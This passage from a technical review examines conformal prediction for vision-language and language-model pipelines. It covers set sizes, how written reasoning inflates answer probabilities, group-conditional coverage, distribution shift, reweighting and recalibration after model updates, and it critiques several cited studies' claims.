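Coverage stayed near 90% in most cases, so the guarantee largely held on the hard datasets too, but it was of little use there. On MMMU-Pro, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters kept an average of 9.2 of 10 options, no fewer than random scores would keep. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably return smaller sets.

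Azad and colleagues conclude that larger models estimate their own uncertainty better, because sets shrink as accuracy rises (a correlation of about −0.75). That correlation is weak evidence about the scores, because any model that is right 90% of the time can meet the target with one option per question. It is fairer to compare models of equal accuracy. On the medical images, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B were both right about 58% of the time, but GPT-4o mini's sets averaged 3.1 options and Gemma's averaged 3.8. Gemma's coverage was two percentage points higher, which explains some of the gap. The rest presumably comes from how well each model's probabilities rank the options.

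The choice of score also affects coverage and set size. One alternative to the simple score adds up the probabilities of all options at least as likely as the candidate. With InternVL3 8B on ScienceQA, this summed score gave sets averaging 2.8 options and 98.8% coverage, while the simple score gave 1.0 option and 92.2%. Without ties, coverage would be close to 90%, so many of the summed scores are probably tied. Ties occur when the model gives one option a probability near 1, because the sum for every option then rounds to 1.

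Azad and colleagues recommend the summed score for hard reasoning tasks, where they consider it more robust, but their coverage figures don't support this. On MathVision, the summed score averaged 89.2% coverage across the 16 models, compared with 89.7% for the simple score. Their third score, as printed, is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is the same for every option, so a prediction set would include every option or none. The reported sets contain about one option and have 92% coverage, so they must come from a different formula.

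Many commercial models don't give users access to their probabilities, so Azad and colleagues prompted them to state a likelihood for each option. They checked the method on GPT-4o mini, for which both stated likelihoods and actual probabilities are available. They called the agreement moderate to strong, but the average correlation was only 0.29, and on MMMU-Pro it was 0.04. The results are also hard to use because GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 have exactly the same accuracy, coverage and set size on all six datasets, which can't be right for separate measurements. A designer can still calibrate self-reported likelihoods, since coverage holds for any score, but should expect large sets.

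### Reasoning before answering

Azad and colleagues told their models to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Logic steps in a pipeline often write out their working first, which can make the confidence score less reliable. Welch, Konuk and Smith (*The Cost of Reasoning*, 2026) tested vision-language models with and without written reasoning. They measured how well each confidence estimate ranks right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

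The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B when it answers directly and when it is prompted to reason first. "Agreement" is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. "Self-report" is the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Answer probability | Self-report | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3 → 76.2 | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
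| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9 → 52.1 | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| MMMU-Pro, images only | 38.1 → 46.0 | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6 → 70.4 | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

Answer probability got worse at ranking answers on every dataset, even where accuracy improved. On MathVista, it was worse still for a version of the model trained to reason. That version was right 80.3% of the time, but its answer probability ranked answers no better than chance (0.01).

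Welch and colleagues attribute this to what they call implicit answer conditioning. The model reaches an answer during its reasoning, before it writes the final answer. The final answer is then easy to predict from the preceding text, so it gets a high probability whether or not it is true. In one example, the model measures an object at 3 inches when the correct length is 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the reasoning proceeds.

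The researchers tested this explanation on 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the reasoning mentioned the eventual answer. They blanked out those mentions and recomputed the answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. The length of the reasoning isn't the cause, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

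Welch and colleagues recommend agreement between samples, which was mostly unaffected by the problem. It lost half its value on pet breeds, however, so their description of it as robust is too generous there. That dataset is the closest of the four to a pure perception step, and reasoning made every estimate on it worse. This suggests that the model should answer perception steps directly, but can reason first on logic steps, with scores taken from agreement. Agreement would still score a misreading as certain if it recurred in every sample.

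Welch and colleagues didn't build conformal sets, but a hypothetical example shows how overconfidence can enlarge them. Suppose a logic step is right on 80 of 100 charts and always gives its answer a probability of at least 99%. On the other 20 charts, the right answer has a probability of at most 1%. To reach 90% coverage, the threshold must admit the right answer on 10 of those 20, so it admits strings with probabilities of 1% or less on every chart.

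### Why no method can promise coverage for each input

Someone with one blurred chart would like 90% coverage for that chart. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. If a method guarantees coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input, except inputs that recur exactly with positive probability. The paper credits this basic result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014).

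A calibration set almost never contains a second copy of the new image, so the data can't rule out that the right values for this image differ greatly from those for similar ones. A method that has to work in every such case must allow for any value.

Barber and colleagues then ask for less, namely coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all inputs. Ordinary calibration can provide this at a stricter level, because

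$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{group}) \le \frac{P(\text{miss})}{P(\text{group})} .$$

For 90% coverage in every group with at least 5% of the charts, the overall miss rate must be 0.5%. In the example with clean and blurred charts, this widens the margin from 3 million to 8 million on every chart. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can give substantially shorter intervals on average if it must guarantee this coverage for all groups of that size, including ones nobody would think to define.

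One option is to define the groups in advance, for instance as sets of inputs that are close to each other under some distance. Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction to such restricted collections of groups and show that the trade-off depends on how complex the collection is. Zhang and Candès, as cited in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), instead obtain approximate coverage for individual inputs by assuming that the scores follow a mixture distribution.

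### The hardest fifth of the sentences

Misses can be concentrated in the hardest inputs. In a test of PASC, the method that calibrates a whole chain with one score, Kotte sorted the 500 test sentences by the name finder's score and split them into fifths. In the four easier fifths, joint coverage was 100% under every method. In the hardest fifth, it was 30% with separate calibration, 67% with the union bound and 82% with PASC. PASC therefore missed 18% of the hardest fifth, although its overall coverage was 96.4%.

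Part of this pattern follows from how Kotte sorted the sentences. The sorting used the same score as the threshold, so the sentences above the threshold had to fall in the last fifth. PASC leads there because its threshold is looser. The published scores measure confidence in predicted labels, so a sentence can count as "covered" even if its predicted label is wrong.

Grouping sentences by the type of name they contain avoids the circular sorting. With separate calibration, coverage was 84.0% for sentences with names of people and 71.9% for those with miscellaneous names. With PASC, it was 97.3% and 91.2%. The gap is smaller than the one between the fifths but in the same direction, though only 57 sentences had miscellaneous names.

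### Separate thresholds for groups

If a designer can tell blurred charts from clean ones, the simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each. The proof for a single threshold then applies within each group, provided that the designer sorts charts by the same rule in calibration and in use. Fayyazi and Akrami already do this for types of steps. Each threshold needs enough calibration data from its own group. With 200 blurred charts for calibration, the long-run coverage on them is typically within about four points of 90%.

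Groups can also overlap. The same chart may be blurred, use a logarithmic axis and have labels in two languages. Three such properties give eight combinations and ten give 1,024, most of which have hardly any calibration charts.

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups without splitting the data. They let the threshold depend on the input through a small number of features, for example

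$$\hat q(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{blurred}(x) + \beta_2 \cdot \text{log axis}(x),$$

where each feature is 1 if the chart has the property and 0 otherwise. Quantile regression finds the coefficients. For a 90% target, it charges 0.9 for every unit by which a score exceeds its threshold and 0.1 for every unit by which it falls short. At the minimum, about 10% of the scores lie above the threshold, both overall and among the blurred charts. If too many blurred charts lay above it, raising $\beta_1$ would lower the total charge.

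The new chart has to take part in the regression so that the method treats all $n+1$ charts alike. Its score is unknown, so the method tries each possible value and keeps the candidates whose score stays at or below the fitted threshold. The resulting guarantee is

$$E\big[f(X)\,\mathbf 1\{Y \in C(X)\}\big] \ge (1-\alpha)\,E[f(X)]$$

for every non-negative function $f$ that the features can form. Taking $f$ as the indicator of blurred charts gives at least 90% coverage on blurred charts, and likewise for charts with logarithmic axes.

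Coverage exceeds its target only slightly if there are few coefficients. With three coefficients and 1,000 independent charts, the excess for a group that makes up 20% of the charts is at most 1.5 percentage points, assuming no ties. For a pipeline, useful features might include image resolution, the type of step and its position in the graph, but the guarantee does not extend to properties left out of the features.

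### Tests on altered and unfamiliar inputs

Fayyazi and Akrami tested Proof-of-Perception on altered photographs from TextVQA. The coverage column refers to text steps.

| Change to the image | Answer quality (F1) | Coverage (%) | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 90.7 | 12.4 |
| Different fonts | 70.8 | 90.1 | 13.3 |
| 10% clutter | 70.2 | 89.9 | 13.6 |
| Warp of 3 degrees | 71.4 | 90.3 | 12.9 |
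| Shuffled panels | 69.6 | 89.8 | 13.8 |

On the altered images, coverage falls by at most 0.9 points, answer quality falls by up to 3.3 points, and the controller uses more resources. A well-calibrated system should respond to harder inputs this way. But the image alterations are mild and resemble those in the mined calibration examples.

Azad and colleagues calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, using the summed score. Average coverage was 92.8%, compared with 93.5% when they calibrated and tested on two halves of the same dataset, and they describe this as strong generalisation. The average combines coverage that was too high with coverage that was too low. A threshold from ScienceQA covered 100% of MMMU-Pro, while a threshold from MMMU-Pro covered only 83% of MMMU and 83% of the medical questions.

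Kotte calibrated on news text and tested on Twitter posts and Wikipedia text. With separate calibration, joint coverage dropped from 86.5% to 64.8% on Twitter and 59.0% on Wikipedia. The union bound and PASC each reached 100% on both sources, which Kotte presents as robustness.

Perfect coverage under new conditions can mean that the threshold is loose. On a chart whose axis ends at 60 million, a margin of 60 million around any estimate covers every bar. A valid method with a 90% target wouldn't be expected to cover more of an unfamiliar source than of the news text it was calibrated on, where PASC had 96.4% coverage. Kotte doesn't report set sizes or the accuracy of accepted outputs for the new sources, so we can't tell whether the 100% coverage comes from a robust pipeline or a permissive one. It was also luck that coverage rose rather than fell, since a different source might have pushed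 scores above even the loose threshold.

### When every set misses

Li tested six language models that were trained and calibrated to classify traffic from one computer network on 2,000 samples from another. Each model was tested in both directions between the two networks. In all 12 tests, the conformal sets never contained the right category, even though two of the models ranked it first on more than three quarters of the samples. Accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 78%.

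This happened because the models were almost certain of their answers on familiar traffic, so calibration produced very strict cut-offs. In one direction, for example, Qwen-3 32B had to give a category a probability of at least 0.988 for it to pass. On the new traffic, the highest probability it gave to any correct category was 0.866. A more accurate model can therefore be more fragile, because if it is nearly certain during calibration, even a small loss of confidence can put correct answers below the cut-off.

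The failure could be detected without labels because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. An empty set always misses, so under the conditions of calibration the average share of empty sets can't exceed the allowed miss rate. If that rate is 5% and 20 of 100 inputs produce empty sets, the designer has good reason to stop the pipeline. A controller that treats small sets as a sign of certainty would instead accept the empty ones.

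Some chart steps would give no such warning, because their intervals or sets can never be empty. An interval built with the distance score always contains the reader's own estimate, and a set built with the overlap score always contains the detector's top box. Even for text, a reader that confidently mistakes one unfamiliar character for another returns a single wrong string, which looks like a normal result. Monitoring set sizes catches a loss of confidence, but a designer still needs occasional labelled checks to catch confident errors.

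### Reweighting for a known shift

If the designer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, the old calibration data may still be usable. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber, Candès and Aaditya Ramdas (2019) introduced weighted calibration for this purpose in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Let $w(x)$ be the ratio of how common an input is now to how common it was in calibration. Each calibration score then gets the weight

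$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(X_{n+1})} ,$$

and the rest goes to an infinite score. The threshold then follows as in Lee and colleagues' method for grouped data.

In the phone example, blurred charts rise from 20% to 50% of the total. Each blurred chart gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each clean one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The threshold rises from 3 million to about 4.6 million, which brings average coverage back to 90%, but coverage is still uneven, at only about 80% for blurred charts. Because the weights are unequal, the 1,000 charts now provide about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones.

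Reweighting needs the ratio for every input. A designer can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones, which requires no labeled correct outputs, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate's accuracy. Reweighting also assumes that the distribution of correct outputs for a given image hasn't changed. This is plausible for reading a chart, since the image largely determines the correct value. Reweighting can't help with kinds of input that calibration never included, such as photographs of charts when the calibration set had only clean charts.

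Group thresholds make the ratio unnecessary in simple cases. If blurred and clean charts each have 90% coverage, any mixture of the two does as well. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès extend this guarantee to every shift whose ratio can be expressed using the chosen features. This is a strong practical reason to use their method, because designers can often guess which properties will change but not by how much.

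### Bounds when the shift is unknown

Even when the ratio is unknown, the loss of coverage can be bounded. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the distribution of new inputs and their correct outputs is at distance $d$ from the calibration distribution, coverage can fall by at most $d$. Raising the share of blurred charts from 20% to 50% gives a distance of 0.3, so the bound guarantees at least 60% coverage, compared with the actual 79%.

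Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, let the designer give more weight to calibration examples that probably resemble the new input, such as last month's charts. With weights fixed in advance,

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_i ,$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the normalised weight of example $i$ and $d_i$ is how far the distribution of the whole dataset moves when example $i$ and the new input trade places. Under exchangeability, every $d_i$ is zero. If conditions drift slowly, recent examples have small distances, and weighting them heavily keeps the loss small. Nobody observes the distances, however, so the formula is better at justifying a choice of weights than at producing a figure for a user.

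Kang and colleagues calculate certified coverage by assuming a limit on how much someone has altered an image's pixels. Their system raised certified coverage by up to 12% on traffic signs. Such a limit suits deliberate tampering better than ordinary changes, because a new font or camera can alter many pixels by a large amount.

Li advises recalibrating on data from the new environment or using adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. The adaptive method adjusts the allowed miss rate after each prediction:

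$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so the two balance at one miss in ten. This keeps the long-run miss rate near 10% however the inputs change. It requires the right output soon after each prediction, which a pipeline that reads charts for paying users rarely gets.

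### Replacing a model or tool

A new text reader changes the scores even if the charts stay the same, so none of the input weights above can correct for it. A more accurate reader can lower coverage. Suppose the old reader was right on 80% of labels, and its sets covered 90% with a cut-off at a probability of 0.15. The new reader is right on 87% and always gives its answer a probability of at least 0.99. Under the old cut-off, every set now holds a single string, so coverage falls to 87%.

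When Kotte deliberately set the name finder's threshold using scores from the linking stage, the name finder's coverage fell to 56.6%, against a target of 90%. This is the nearest measurement to the effect of replacing a reader with a newer version and keeping the old threshold. That would usually be a milder mismatch, but the threshold has no coverage guarantee in either case. It also has none if written reasoning is switched on after calibration, because that changes answer probabilities so much.

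Recalibrating takes little work if the team has kept its calibration images and labels. For a text reader that works directly on the image, the team only has to run the new reader on the old images and recompute the threshold. Later steps take more work because their inputs have changed. If annotators judged each step's output against its original input, some of the labels no longer apply. Teams that use a model through a provider's interface also need a fixed version, because an unannounced update would change the scores without any visible change in the pipeline.
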